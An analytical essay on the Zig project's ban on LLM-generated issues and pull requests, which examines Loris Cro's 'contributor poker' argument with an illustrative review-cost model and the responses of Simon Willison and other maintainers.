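# Zig's "contributor poker" argument for banning AI-generated pull requests

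## Zig, pull requests and the people who review them

Contributor poker means choosing whose code to review based more on what the person may later do for a project than on the value of the code itself. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation described the idea on 29 April 2026 in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, a post on his personal website. He used it to explain why the team behind Zig, a programming language, refuses contributions made with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that writes text and code. Cro argued that reviewers' time is scarce and that a newcomer who relies on an LLM is a poor bet for it. Whether he is right depends a good deal on how open-source software is made and on how few people work on Zig.

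### The language and its users

Zig is a systems programming language, used when programmers want close control over a computer's memory and processor. Its creator, Andrew Kelley, wants it to replace C, the half-century-old language of the Linux kernel. In *Zig 2026*, a video interview with JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, he traced Zig back to his attempts to write an audio recording and mixing program in JavaScript, Go, Rust and C++. Each language caused a different problem. Go reclaims unused memory while a program runs, which can delay live audio enough to cause an audible glitch. In C++, a small typo could corrupt memory and take him weeks to debug. He decided the languages were at fault and started his own.

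That was about ten years ago, and Zig still has no version 1.0. Kelley treats 1.0 as a promise of backwards compatibility, meaning that programs that work with one release should keep working with the next. Until then the team is free to change the language, and does. Version 0.16.0 came out on 14 April 2026, two weeks before Cro's post. The Zig Software Foundation's *0.17.0 Release Notes*, from that autumn, still place 1.0 at the end of a roadmap and list several pieces of syntax that the team had just removed. Anyone reviewing a change to Zig therefore has to judge it against a design that is not yet settled.

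Even so, people build serious software with Zig. TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, is written in it, as is Mitchell Hashimoto's Ghostty, a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands). Uber doesn't use the language itself, but uses Zig's toolchain (the compiler and the utilities around it) to build programs that mix Go and C for a different type of processor. Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, was another well-known Zig project until its developers rewrote it in Rust in 2026.

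### How an outside change gets in

Zig's licence lets anyone copy the source code and alter the copy. Someone outside the project who wants to change the official version sends a pull request (PR), a proposed change that a person with authority must review before it becomes part of the code.

A contributor starts by choosing a problem. In the October 2025 version of *Contributing*, Zig's guide for outsiders, Kelley pointed newcomers to tasks labeled "Contributor Friendly", which are limited in scope or require little knowledge of the compiler's internals. He also warned them against working on language changes that hadn't been accepted, since that work might be wasted. The contributor then builds the compiler from source, makes the change, tests it and submits the PR.

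Next, the project's servers run automated tests on the change, a practice called continuous integration (CI). Zig's full test suite can take more than an hour, partly because the same code has to work on many combinations of processor and operating system. CI catches changes that do not compile or that break something covered by a test. It cannot determine whether a change fits the design, whether a simpler one would do, or what happens in situations nobody thought to test.

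So a person reads it, asks questions and requests changes. The author revises the code and CI runs again. This may happen several times before somebody merges the PR, making it part of the official code. Cro expects contributors to take responsibility for their code for a while after the merge, because some faults surface only later and the person who has thought hardest about the problem is well placed to help fix them.

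All this takes effort, and Cro wrote that maintainers would often spend less of it making a change themselves than getting someone else's version ready to merge. Suppose a function in Zig's standard library reads a whole number from text and crashes when the text is empty. A maintainer who knows the function can add a check and a short test in fifteen minutes.

Now suppose a newcomer sends the fix. Their PR adds the check only to the program where they hit the crash, so every other program that calls the function will still fail. The reviewer has to reproduce the crash, notice the other callers and write an explanation. A week later a second version arrives with the check in the right place, but it treats empty text as the number zero, which would hide mistakes in other people's data. The reviewer returns to the PR and explains why an error is better than a wrong answer. The third version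 is correct but has no test. By the time the reviewer merges the fix, they have spent perhaps an hour, in four or five sittings, on a change the maintainer could have made in fifteen minutes, and the code is no better than the maintainer's would have been. The project's gain, if any, is a contributor who now knows how the library handles errors and may need less help next time.

### Who does the reviewing

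The core team has the authority to merge pull requests. In the Zig Software Foundation's *Welcoming Our Newest Core Team Members* (2026), Kelley described its members as people whose judgement he trusts to review and merge PRs, change the main code directly and lead whole components of the compiler. The foundation's page listed fifteen members in July 2026, five of whom had joined in June, after Cro's post. By comparison, 206 people contributed changes to version 0.17.0 over five months.

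The core team has no separate hiring process. Kelley invites new members, and *Interfacing with Zig, a BDFL-run Project* (Cro, 2021) lists a record of high-quality code as the prerequisite. (BDFL is programmers' slang for "benevolent dictator for life", a founder who keeps the final say.) Kelley confirmed in June 2026 that every core team member so far had been an active contributor first. He thinks this works better than a job interview because candidates have already done the work in public, though he conceded in the same announcement that it had produced an all-male team. New members are also next in line for paid contracts when there is money. A first PR to Zig can therefore lead to a job, and its reviewer may be assessing a future colleague.

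Reviewers have been short of time for years. In the Zig Software Foundation's founding announcement (2020), Kelley wrote that merging PRs had already become a full-time job and was delaying version 1.0. That was well before LLMs could write usable code in any quantity, so whatever they have added to the load, they did not create the shortage. Kelley's *2025 Financial Report and Fundraiser*, from September of that year, has figures for how long the team took to close a PR:

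| Period | Average time to close a PR |
|---|---|
| Whole history of the project | 16 days |
| Preceding year | 30 days |
| Preceding month | 2 months |

These averages are rough, because a week spent clearing out very old PRs raises them. But the times for issues (bug reports and requests) had also lengthened, from seven months over the project's history to more than a year in the latest month. In the JetBrains interview, recorded shortly before the April 2026 release, Kelley said more than 200 PRs were waiting for review.

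### The foundation and its money

The Zig Software Foundation pays some core team members, and the others are volunteers. Kelley set up the foundation in July 2020 as a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt US charity, because he did not want investors whose first concern would be profit. Its mission is to promote and develop the language and to educate, which includes "teaching the next generation of programmers". Kelley cites this educational mission in defence of the AI ban.

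The foundation is small. According to Kelley's 2025 report, it took in $670,672.59 in 2024 and spent $520,748.91. Hashimoto gave $150,000 of that income, half of what he had pledged, and without it the foundation would have finished the year about $76 short. Kelley wrote that neither he nor Hashimoto wanted a single donor to matter so much.

The foundation's only employee is Kelley, who earned $154,263 in 2024 as lead software engineer. Everyone else it pays is a contractor. Contractors received $306,362 that year at $60 an hour, which comes to roughly 5,100 hours, or two and a half people working full time. In the interview, Kelley said the foundation had about five contractors on full-time pay, which is more than it paid for in 2024. It may well be able to pay that many in 2026, since TigerBeetle and another company, Synadia, pledged $512,000 in October 2025, according to a thread on the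 Zig forum Ziggit. But in July 2026 the foundation's list of news posts still had no accounts for 2025. Kelley also recalled that 91% of a year's money had gone to contractors. In 2024 their share of spending was 59%, and it reaches 91% only if one adds his own salary and the taxes.

In 2023, contractors received $308,103 at the same hourly rate as in 2024, according to Kelley's *2024 Financial Report and Fundraiser*. The foundation could therefore buy about as much of their time in 2024 as the year before, while by Kelley's account the number of people filing issues and sending PRs was climbing fast. In September 2025 he warned that regular donations would not cover renewing everyone's contract.

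Larger gifts have eased this. Hashimoto (2026) announced in *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation* a pledge that brought his family's total to $700,000. But money is only part of the difficulty. When the JetBrains interviewer asked Kelley what he would do with $100 million, he said he would put it in the bank and stop fundraising for a century. He thought he might go somewhat above five people, but that more than ten would be pushing it, because he has neither the skill nor the wish to manage a big team. Zig's shortage of reviewers is therefore partly the result of a decision to keep the team small. Cro, whose argument starts from that shortage, takes the decision as given.

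### Kelley and Cro

Kelley holds most of the formal power. Besides his paid job, he is president of the foundation's board. He also has the final say on the language's design, which the board does not vote on.

Cro has been the foundation's VP of Community since it began. In his announcement, Kelley gave him the job of widening the language's use, bringing people into the project and raising money from companies and public research funds. Zig users already knew him as the host of an online show about the language. Since 2021 he has been paid for enough hours to do the work full time. He is listed as a member of the core team, and he and Kelley moderate the project's official spaces together. Cro writes about contributors as an investment, and it is his job to recruit them and to persuade donors that the foundation uses its money well.

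Cro's post is not an official document, but the idea is not his alone. Kelley used the phrase "contributor poker" in the JetBrains interview, before Cro published the post, and introduced it as something "we" like to say.

### The ban as it stood in April 2026

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about LLMs, copied out Zig's rule on 30 April, the day after Cro's post. It had three lines:

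- "No LLMs for issues." This covers bug reports as well as requests for new features.
- "No LLMs for pull requests." Cro's argument is mostly about this line.
- "No LLMs for comments on the bug tracker, including translation." The bug tracker is the public list of issues, with a discussion under each. People who are not comfortable in English may post in their own language and leave it to readers to find a translation tool.

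The rule makes no exception for good code, light use of AI or contributors who disclose it. Two of its three lines are about conversation rather than code.

Cro was explaining an existing rule. Kelley's contributor guide contained the same three prohibitions, in almost the same words, on 2 October 2025, nearly seven months earlier. The only explanation Kelley gave under them was one sentence, "We are makers, not consumers". That November, in the Zig Software Foundation's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025), he announced that Zig was moving from the code-hosting site GitHub to Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative. He wrote that he looked forward to fewer violations of "our strict no LLM / no AI policy", and he partly blamed the violations on GitHub, which was pressing its users to file issues with its AI assistant. By July 2026, Zig's *Code of Conduct* contained a longer and stricter version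 of the rule.

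## Cro's argument, step by step

Kelley's contributor guide gave outsiders one sentence of explanation for the ban. Cro gave them a whole post, and AI does not come into it until about halfway through. He begins with what an open-source project gives away and what it gets in return, and presents the ban as a consequence. Set out as premises and a conclusion, his argument runs like this:

1. A PR often costs the core team more work than it saves.
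2. Contributing is an iterated game, meaning one that the same people play over many rounds, and most of a contributor's value comes in the later rounds.
3. It therefore pays to help newcomers whose first PR is imperfect. The reviewer's time is a bet on the person.
4. Zig now gets far more PRs than the core team can review, so a bet on one newcomer uses up time that another could have had.
5. Most of the LLM-based PRs that Zig has received were bad.
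6. Therefore it is irrational to bet on LLM users while other newcomers are waiting.

The first four premises would make sense if LLMs did not exist, and someone who dislikes the ban could accept all of them.

### The bet on a newcomer

Cro considers and rejects a policy of taking only PRs that arrive nearly finished, which would be the obvious way for a busy project to avoid the work of coaching newcomers. Zig's reviewers try to help new people get their work in, and he says they do it because it is smart as well as right. Someone who gets help with a first PR may go on to send more code and need less help. Cro even says that open source, done well, can produce better software than most other ways of developing it, for much less money.

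Cro applies the poker saying "you play the person, not the cards" to code review, where the cards are the contents of a first PR and the person is its author. The analogy conveys that a first PR is weak evidence of how valuable its author will be, and that the reviewer has to put in the time before finding out. It is a little loose, because a poker player studies opponents in order to take their money, while a reviewer wants the newcomer to do well. The reviewer is closer to someone who pays a promising player's entry fee in return for a share of later winnings.

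The bet succeeds when the core team comes to trust the contributor. Cro says this requires the contributor to know the code and the problem, and the core team to believe that the contributor thought through everything the PR changes and looked for the best approach. A solution that happens to pass CI is not enough for him, because people who build on Zig are making their own bet on the foundation and the quality of its work.

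The Zig Software Foundation's *Matthew Lugg Joins the Core Zig Team* (2024) shows how this looks in practice. Lugg began contributing at the start of 2023, went straight to difficult parts of the compiler, and was on the core team by February 2024. The foundation praised him for working out his own opinions from scratch and taking the trouble to explain them to everyone else. CI cannot detect either habit, so a reviewer has to learn about them by talking to a PR's author, usually more than once.

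### Liptak, Denis and an earlier example

Cro names two people on whom the bet paid off. Ryan Liptak gave Zig the ability to compile Windows resource scripts, text files that specify details such as a Windows program's icon. His compiler, *resinator*, is a from-scratch replacement for Microsoft's rc.exe that also runs on other operating systems. Liptak relied on fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, to learn how rc.exe handles odd cases and check whether resinator does the same. The two tools produce byte-for-byte identical output on every resource script in a large collection of Windows sample programs.

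The resource compiler entered Zig through two PRs, and the Zig Software Foundation's *0.12.0 Release Notes* listed it as a new feature of the toolchain. Liptak stayed with the project, and in June 2026 the Foundation welcomed him and four others to the core team. That October he wrote an entry in the Foundation's *Devlog* (2026) explaining a language change first proposed in 2016, which requires programmers to add parentheses to certain expressions that people tend to misread. He credited another contributor, CMDRZero, with writing the code.

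Frank Denis, Cro's other example, worked on std.crypto, the part of Zig's standard library that handles encryption and related tasks. Cro says he wouldn't know how to begin putting a price on that work. *Commit Graph*, a copy of the project's change history, shows Denis adding a family of fast ciphers called AEGIS in September 2020. Kelley merged that PR himself, about four hours after Denis's last revision. A more recent copy, *Commit graph*, shows Denis still contributing five years later, in November 2025, when he sped up a hash function (which computes a short fingerprint of a piece of data) by spreading its work over several threads.

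The idea is older than Zig's trouble with LLMs. Cro's *Playing the Open Source Game*, from 2021, describes how Jakub Konka started by contributing parts of Zig's support for WASI, an interface that lets WebAssembly programs talk to an operating system. Konka went on to reverse engineer the format of programs for Apple's new processors and write a linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program. According to Cro, this made Zig the first C compiler that could build for those processors from any other platform it supported. Konka then left Microsoft to become the project's first full-time core contributor.

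These stories are all successes. Cro names nobody who took up weeks of a reviewer's time and then disappeared, though there must be such people, and he doesn't estimate how often a bet succeeds. If success means joining the core team, it can't be very common, since the team has fifteen seats and 268 people contributed to version 0.12.0 alone. Trusted contributors are a larger group, but neither Cro nor Kelley has said how large.

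The successful contributors were not all risky bets, either. Before joining Zig, Konka had been a core contributor to Wasmtime, a well-known program for running WebAssembly, so anyone who looked him up could have judged him on more than his first PR.

### More bets than the team can place

Cro writes that in Zig's early days the team could invest in every newcomer. Kelley's four-hour merge fits that description. Waits have since grown. In January 2024, Kelley reported that PRs had taken an average of 18 days to close over the preceding year. The figure in Kelley's September 2025 report was 30 days.

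Cro admits that good PRs have sometimes waited a long time for a review, and that some valuable contributors may have lost interest as a result. He gives no example, but the foundation's devlog has a possible one. In August 2026 Zig gained a check that catches a common memory error in programs that use growable lists. It came from a PR that Leo Emar-Kar had first opened in 2025. There may have been other reasons for the delay. But if people like him give up while waiting in a long queue, the project loses some of the contributors it was trying to find.

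Neither of Kelley's reports separates PRs made with LLMs from the rest. Cro makes only a modest claim about the queue, that the shortage is a hard problem in itself and that AI has made it worse.

### What the LLM-based pull requests looked like

Cro describes three sorts of LLM contribution, and they cost a reviewer time in different ways.

Some AI-generated PRs were drive-by PRs, from people who had no evident plan to stay. They were full of hallucinations, things an LLM makes up, such as a call to a function that does not exist, and the code would not compile. A reviewer can dismiss one within minutes, so the damage comes from the number of them. Cro calls them background noise.

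Others were first PRs of 10,000 lines, which Cro calls "insane". A single one is enough to do damage, because a reviewer who took it seriously would need to spend days on someone whose judgement the team had no reason to trust yet.

Other PRs fell between these extremes and looked fine. Some of the contributors said they had not used an LLM. But when the reviewer asked questions, the contributors' answers made it clear that they were putting the questions to an LLM and passing along its replies, mistakes included. These PRs probably take the most reviewer time for their size, because the reviewer has already read the code and started a conversation before discovering that the contributor doesn't understand it.

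The relayed replies are also Cro's best evidence, because his conclusion is about people and most of what he reports is about code. A clumsy hand-written PR doesn't count against a newcomer in contributor poker, so there has to be a reason why a clumsy generated one should. The replies are part of that reason. Someone who can discuss their poor patch may write a better one next month, but if they can't discuss it, the reviewer can't tell what they know or whether they are learning.

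Cro says that "the overwhelming majority" of LLM-based contributions to Zig were like this, but he doesn't say how many there were, over what period, or what share of other newcomers' PRs were bad. There are also two reasons to think this record makes LLM users look worse than they are in general. First, reviewers often recognise LLM-based PRs by their faults, so a good one may pass as ordinary work and not be counted. Second, Zig had banned such PRs since at least October 2025. Anyone who sent one after that had either not read the rules or decided to ignore them, while LLM users who respected the ban stayed away. Some of the bad behaviour that Cro cites to defend the ban may therefore reflect which LLM users still sent PRs under it.

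Cro concedes that what Zig received was "clearly a misuse of the tool", and he does not think it is all that AI amounts to. He also says the policy may change as the team learns more, and that somebody could in theory use LLMs and be a valid contributor. An example of a skilled programmer who works well with an LLM therefore does not refute his argument, which is only that looking for such people is a poor use of time when so many other contributors are waiting.

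### A model with invented numbers

There is no arithmetic in Cro's post, but a small model makes it easier to see how his premises fit together and when they would fail. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Zig. The net return on reviewing a newcomer's PR is

net return = m + pV − c

where m is the value of the patch itself, p is the chance that its author becomes a trusted contributor, V is what a trusted contributor is later worth to the project, and c is the cost of the review. Everything except p is in hours of core-team time.

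The fix for empty text saved a maintainer fifteen minutes but took an hour to review, so on its own it lost the project 45 minutes. But if a trusted contributor is worth 200 hours, a 1 in 250 chance that this newcomer becomes one is enough to make up for the loss. So it can be smart to help with an imperfect PR.

Now suppose the core team has 100 hours for reviewing newcomers' pull requests and each review takes 5 hours, so the team can do twenty reviews. Suppose also that a trusted contributor is still worth 200 hours and that the patches themselves are worth nothing. Reviewing a newcomer with a 10% chance of becoming trusted gains the project an average of 0.10 × 200 − 5 = 15 hours. With a 2% chance, the result is 0.02 × 200 − 5 = −1, a loss of one hour. If all twenty reviews go to people with a 10% chance, the project gains 300 hours. If eight of them go to people with a 2% chance, it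 gains 12 × 15 − 8 × 1 = 172 hours.

The argument holds even if some LLM users would work out as contributors. If they had a 6% chance, each five-hour review of their work would return +7 hours, which is worthwhile. But spending those five hours on somebody else in the queue would return +15, so reviewing the LLM user's work is still the wrong choice.

The table adds two cases. Its last column shows the return per hour of review, which is the figure to compare when the team is short of review time.

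| First PR | m | p | c | Net return | Return per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer without an LLM | 0 | 10% | 5 | +15 | +3.0 |
| LLM user, 6% chance | 0 | 6% | 5 | +7 | +1.4 |
| LLM user, 2% chance | 0 | 2% | 5 | −1 | −0.2 |
| LLM user, 2% chance, valuable patch | 20 | 2% | 5 | +19 | +3.8 |
| 10,000-line PR, 10% chance | 0 | 10% | 50 | −30 | −0.6 |

Reviewing the 10,000-line PR loses Zig 30 hours, even though its author is as likely to become a trusted contributor as a newcomer who doesn't use an LLM. The review would return as much per hour as an ordinary one only if the author were certain to become trusted. The same would be true if the author had typed every line by hand, so Zig could refuse enormous first PRs on these grounds without asking how they were written.

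The valuable patch is more awkward for Cro. Its author is a bad bet, but the patch would save the core team 20 hours, so reviewing it returns more than reviewing a promising newcomer's work. Judging the contributor and ignoring the patch makes sense only when the patch is worth little. If LLMs come to write better code, m goes up, but p may not change. The case for turning away these patches could then get weaker even if everything Cro believes about the people remained true.

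The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that review time is scarce. Suppose that only twelve newcomers without LLMs had sent pull requests, and that the eight LLM users each had a 6% chance. Reviewing the twelve would return 180 hours and leave 40 of the 100 review hours unused. Reviewing everybody would return 236, so the project would lose 56 hours by refusing the LLM users. Zig is far from that position because its queue is long. A project with a short queue could agree with Cro about everything else and still have no reason to copy the ban.

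The other condition is that reviewers have a usable signal of a newcomer's prospects. In the example, the difference between 300 hours and 172 comes from not knowing which newcomers have poor prospects. LLM use helps to reduce that difference only if it is associated with a lower chance of becoming trusted, and only if reviewers can recognise it before they spend the five hours. One of the first things readers disputed was whether reviewers can recognise it at all. Reviewers must also be able to learn something from it that they could not learn as easily from the length of the PR or the author's answer to a simple question. Cro does not compare LLM use with other signals.

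### Lower priority or a ban

The contributor poker model supports a weaker rule than Zig's. It gives reviewers a reason to look at LLM users' PRs after other people's, but Zig refuses such PRs altogether, and Cro's post defends the refusal. Willison (2026), in *30th April 2026*, called the post the best articulation he had seen of a blanket ban.

In the Ziggit discussion of the post, though, Cro wrote that even if Zig did allow LLM contributions, it would be irrational to prioritise one of them over a PR made without an LLM. Zig's queue is so long that reviewers would seldom reach the back of it, so for most LLM users this priority rule would have nearly the same effect as a ban. But it would let a reviewer who noticed a valuable LLM-generated patch move it forward, while a ban excludes the patch however many hours it would save.

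To justify a ban rather than just lower priority, Cro also needs to show that finding the good LLM-based PRs takes too much effort. He made this point on Ziggit, saying it makes no sense to do the extra work of finding out what is going on with an LLM PR while so many others are waiting.

The model gives this some support. Suppose a reviewer needs the first of the five hours to tell whether an LLM user's patch is worth 20 hours or nothing, and drops the worthless ones at that point. A good patch returns +19 hours and takes five hours to review. If the reviewer has also spent an hour on one worthless patch, the total is +18 for six hours, or +3 per hour, the same as for an ordinary newcomer. With two worthless patches for every good one, the return per hour is lower than a newcomer's. On these numbers, at least half of the LLM-based PRs would have to be very good for the search to be worthwhile,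 and Cro reports that the overwhelming majority were bad.

The case for a ban is therefore reasonable where good patches are rare and hard to identify. It is weaker where someone can identify them quickly, for instance when a patch fixes a fault that the core team has already studied and includes a test that proves it. The case barely applies to people the team already trusts. Reviewers know how these people work and whether they answer questions honestly, so accepting their patches is no longer a bet. Zig's rule covers them too, but that part of the rule needs a justification other than contributor poker.

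### The prediction claim and the learning claim

One possible reason for the ban is that LLMs are bad for the people who use them. Cro mostly relies on a different claim, though the two are easy to confuse.

The prediction claim is that LLM use signals a lower chance that a newcomer will become trusted. The post relies on this claim without quite stating it. Cro calls LLM use a "risk factor" and offers the bad PRs as evidence. He was more explicit on Ziggit, where he wrote that LLM use "at the very least correlates" with a higher probability that the contributor will never become trusted. The claim requires only a correlation. Even if LLMs did no harm to anyone's abilities and were simply popular with people who want a quick contribution to their name, a reviewer deciding whom to help would have the same reason to pass over LLM users.

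The learning claim is that LLM use itself keeps a newcomer from learning through review. Cro only comes close to this claim in the post, when he says that Zig's "business model" depends on offering contributors a place where they can improve their systems thinking. On Ziggit he made it directly, writing that LLMs are "inherently tools for offloading the work of thinking a problem through" and that using them tends to weaken a person's ability to gain insight into the problem, which makes trust harder to build. To support this, he cited the experience of another forum member, who had said that something always gets lost when an AI generates the code. One reader accepted that maintainers were suffering from bad PRs but disputed the word "inherently". He compared LLMs to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and said that people do copy code from it without thinking, but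 the site doesn't force them to.

Either claim could be true without the other. Only the learning claim might apply to trusted contributors, since someone who already knows the compiler well could still lose their understanding of it by letting an LLM do the thinking. One could support the prediction claim by following two groups of newcomers and counting how many in each became trusted. The learning claim is harder to support because it requires evidence that the same person would have learned more without the LLM.

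The two claims also imply different things about a newcomer who obeys the ban. Suppose the learning claim is true, and a newcomer has a 6% chance of becoming a trusted contributor if they use an LLM and a 10% chance if they don't. If the ban persuades them to stop using one, their expected value to the project rises by 8 hours in the model.

If only the prediction claim is true, their prospects stay the same. If the eight people with a 2% chance in the earlier example all gave up their LLMs and sent hand-written PRs, reviewers would face the same mixture of twelve and eight, with no LLM use to tell them apart, and the return would drop back to 172 hours. The ban would then help only to the extent that those people left instead of complying. Many probably would leave, because writing a compiler patch by hand is hard work, and somebody who only wanted a quick contribution to their name has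 little reason to do it.

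## Simon Willison and others who found the argument persuasive

Cro's argument reached many programmers through Simon Willison, who relies heavily on LLMs himself and maintains LLM, a command-line program for sending prompts to language models. Willison (2026) wrote that most changes to his projects now come as PRs that an AI coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, opens for him, so his approval of a ban can't be attributed to dislike of the technology. The blogger Hidde de Vries linked to Willison's note in a short post, *Investment in contributors*. De Vries gave contributors' growth as another reason to disallow LLM contributions and credited the point to "(even) Simon Willison".

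In the note of 30 April, Willison praised Cro's post and wrote that the reasoning made a lot of sense to him, but his restatement of it is stronger than the original. He also added a point he had seen elsewhere, that a maintainer could prompt an LLM directly instead of reviewing someone else's LLM output.

### Where Willison goes beyond Cro

Willison explained that Zig invests in contributors and wrote that LLM assistance "breaks that completely". He argued that even if an LLM helps someone submit a perfect PR, the time the Zig team spends reviewing it "does nothing to help them add new, confident, trustworthy contributors". He makes the learning claim without exceptions, which goes further than anything Cro wrote. Even on Ziggit, Cro allowed that a mature enough engineer can explore a problem with an LLM without instantly tainting their reasoning.

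Willison also described growing new contributors as the "primary goal" of reviewing and accepting PRs. In his post, Cro treated newcomers as an investment, with good software as the return. On Ziggit, Cro called long-term trust the main goal of contributor poker, but not of code review in general. If a good patch comes from someone who will never contribute again, the hours it saves are a real gain for Cro but closer to a side benefit on Willison's account. Cro still doubts that looking for such patches is worth the trouble.

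Other people then quoted Willison's wording as if it were Zig's. *Interesting LLM policy for the Zig language*, a post on a Haskell programmers' forum, presented his sentences as the key quote on the project's view. In *The Zig project's rationale for their anti-AI contribution policy*, a Hacker News discussion, one reader quoted them and replied that the conclusion did not follow. He wrote that Zig was assuming fully autonomous agents send the PRs, when people also use LLMs as tools. That is a fair objection to the word "completely", which Willison wrote, not Zig.

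### Whether an LLM user can learn from review

Suppose an LLM wrote the newcomer's fix for empty text, which covered only one program. The reviewer explains that every other caller will still crash. If the newcomer pastes that comment into the LLM and sends back whatever it produces, the reviewer has taught them nothing. But a newcomer who reads the comment, looks up the other callers and works out where the check belongs learns the same lesson as someone who wrote the first version by hand, because the comment was about how the library handles errors. So review can help an LLM user, and Willison's "does nothing" is too strong.

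A weaker version of the learning claim is plausible, though. Someone who wrote the first version by hand has probably spent time reading the surrounding code, so the reviewer's explanation will make more sense to them. It is also easy to slide from one way of using an LLM to the other. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, published a week after his note, Willison (2026) described the "disturbing realization" that vibe coding, which means accepting an LLM's code without really reading it, had begun to converge with his own more disciplined use of coding agents. If that can happen to a programmer with decades of experience, it can also happen to a newcomer who wants a first PR merged.

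Willison's example of a perfect PR is an odd one for a claim about learning, because a reviewer has little to teach its author, however they produced it. The reviewer normally learns about the author from such a PR, since someone who can write a flawless compiler patch alone is an excellent bet as a contributor. If an LLM may have written it, the reviewer learns much less and has to ask questions to find out what the author knows. Willison's sentence is much easier to defend as a claim about trust, which would make it nearly the same as Cro's argument.

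A narrower rule can separate the two kinds of newcomer more accurately than a ban does. Tim Schilling, writing about the Python web framework Django, asked contributors to understand the ticket they are working on, their own solution and the feedback on their PR. Those who do may use an LLM as "a complementary tool". Willison (2026) had quoted this passage on his blog on 17 March, six weeks before he praised Cro's post, so he knew of this alternative. But to apply it, Zig's reviewers would have to talk to each LLM user to find out whether they understood their PR, and Cro's complaint is that reviewers don't have time for such conversations.

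The Haskell forum post offers a case on the other side, from a maintainer of beam, a Haskell database library that they call "famously opaque" to outsiders and sometimes to themselves. Outside contributions had been increasing, some of them made with LLMs, and the maintainer thought that LLMs had given people the confidence to try. They found the work to be of high quality from the start, but this is one maintainer's impression of the patches. They did not say whether the new contributors stayed or came to understand the library, which is what Willison's claim is about. Still, someone who never dares to send a first PR cannot learn from review. Encouraging newcomers would help Zig less than beam, though, because Zig already has more of them than its core team can help.

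### Why not prompt the LLM yourself?

Willison also asked why a maintainer should review and discuss a PR written mostly by an LLM "as opposed to firing up their own LLM to solve the same problem". He did not claim the idea as his own. In January 2026, Steve Ruiz had announced in *Stay away from my trash!* that tldraw, a drawing tool, would soon automatically close PRs from outsiders. He did so even though he writes code with AI himself and the project accepts such code. One Hacker News reader quoted a colleague who made the same point: "We do not need a middleman to talk to AI models."

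The argument concerns m, the value of the patch itself, and addresses what looked like the weakest part of Cro's case, the valuable patch from a contributor who is a poor bet. That patch saves the core team 20 hours only if the team would otherwise need 20 hours to make the change. If a maintainer with an LLM could produce and check an equivalent patch in four hours, m would fall from 20 to 4 and the net return from +19 to +3. Each hour of review would then return 0.6 hours instead of 3.8, far less than the 3.0 from an ordinary newcomer. Better LLMs improve outsiders' patches, but they also make it easier for the maintainer to do without those patches.

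This reasoning applies to hand-written patches too. If the maintainer can get a change in four hours, someone else's version saves four hours, no matter how they wrote it. *I don't want your PRs anymore*, written by a maintainer, accepts that consequence and asks everyone to stop sending code for merging. He says a stranger's patch may hide something malicious, follows the stranger's taste in code, and has to wait for the stranger's replies. He used to accept these drawbacks because writing code took time, but he finds that with LLMs the trade is almost never worth it.

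Willison doesn't account for the possibility that reviewing a PR may produce a colleague. In the model, a newcomer with a 10% chance of becoming trusted is worth 20 hours on average before anyone looks at the patch. The case for prompting the LLM oneself therefore works only where the PR's author is unlikely to become trusted, which needs separate support. Willison relies on the learning claim for that support, so his second argument is only as strong as his first. Another Hacker News reader predicted that projects which allow AI will become more restrictive towards new contributors, as would happen if a maintainer always prompted an LLM and never reviewed PRs.

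Willison's argument also fits Zig poorly, because the ban covers trusted contributors. Even a core team member could not submit code they had prompted an LLM to write, so Zig's alternative to reviewing the valuable patch is still 20 hours of work by hand. The argument makes most sense for maintainers who, like Willison, already work with LLMs.

#### When the outsider brings more than a prompt

Even for those maintainers, the argument depends on an LLM being able to repeat the work in a PR on request. Suppose a user spends two days finding out why a program crashes once in several thousand runs. An LLM can write the one-line fix in seconds, but the user's contribution is the two days of investigation. *I don't want your PRs anymore* gives this kind of help generous credit, counting a good bug report as three quarters of the fix.

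The user can send such a diagnosis without any code. *When it's the maintainer who's AI-pilled* (2026) is a contributor's account of realising that their PRs were scarcely necessary to a project whose maintainer used AI more keenly than they did. A well-written issue was "quite literally a prompt" for the maintainer's own AI. After reading Willison, Sebastian De Deyne wondered in *Zig's anti-LLM contribution policy* (2026) whether his long-standing preference for PRs over issues still made sense if the contributor was just prompting an LLM. He had preferred PRs because the contributor did most of the work.

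The developers of SQLite, a widely used database, refuse code written by AI agents but accept agents' bug reports that include a test case reproducing the fault, Willison (2026) reported that May in *sqlite AGENTS.md*. They also welcome patches that illustrate a possible fix. Zig's rule is stricter because it also bars LLMs from issues, so the user with the two-day diagnosis would have to write it up without one. That may not be much of a burden. One member of Ziggit had already concluded from watching the project that reporting a simple bug works better than sending a simple PR, because the team notices it sooner and can fix it without having to trust anyone.

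Sometimes a written report is not enough. If a fault appears only on a processor that nobody on the core team owns, the team can't tell which of an LLM's suggested fixes work. They need help from the person with the machine, probably several times. Specialised knowledge can make outside help necessary too. The hard part of Ryan Liptak's resource compiler was finding out how Microsoft's program treats strange inputs, and a maintainer who didn't know about those cases would not have known what to ask an LLM for or how to check its answer. Maintainers have good reason to want a lasting relationship with outsiders like these because they can go back to them with more questions.

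One Hacker News reader pointed out that prompting also takes time and tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Another objected that Willison's question applies to open source itself, since people could ask why they should use somebody's project when an LLM could write them their own. One answer is that an established project contains years of testing and decisions that a new prompt would not reproduce, but a careful LLM user's PR can also contain a few days of such work.

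Willison seems to accept this elsewhere. In *Anti-patterns*, part of a guide to working with coding agents, he uses nearly the same words against people who submit code they have not reviewed: "They could have prompted an agent themselves." But he also describes an agent-written PR that deserves a reviewer's time. The change is small, the author is confident that it works, and notes on manual testing or particular design choices show that someone put in effort. The question in his April note covers any PR that an LLM mostly wrote, including one like this.

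### Willison's own pull requests, six months later

By late November 2026 Willison had posted three more items about Zig (a quotation from Kelley and two pieces about Bun's move to Rust), but none of them returned to contributor poker. He did return to the question of how to handle AI-assisted PRs on 2 November, when he released version 0.37 of LLM. He wrote that many maintainers complain of a flood of these PRs, but that he was not finding them a problem, even though LLM gets more of them than any of his other projects. The release included fixes from twelve authors, and almost all of the fixes were AI-assisted. He thinks of such PRs as "bug reports with attached examples", sometimes merging them and sometimes writing his own fix.

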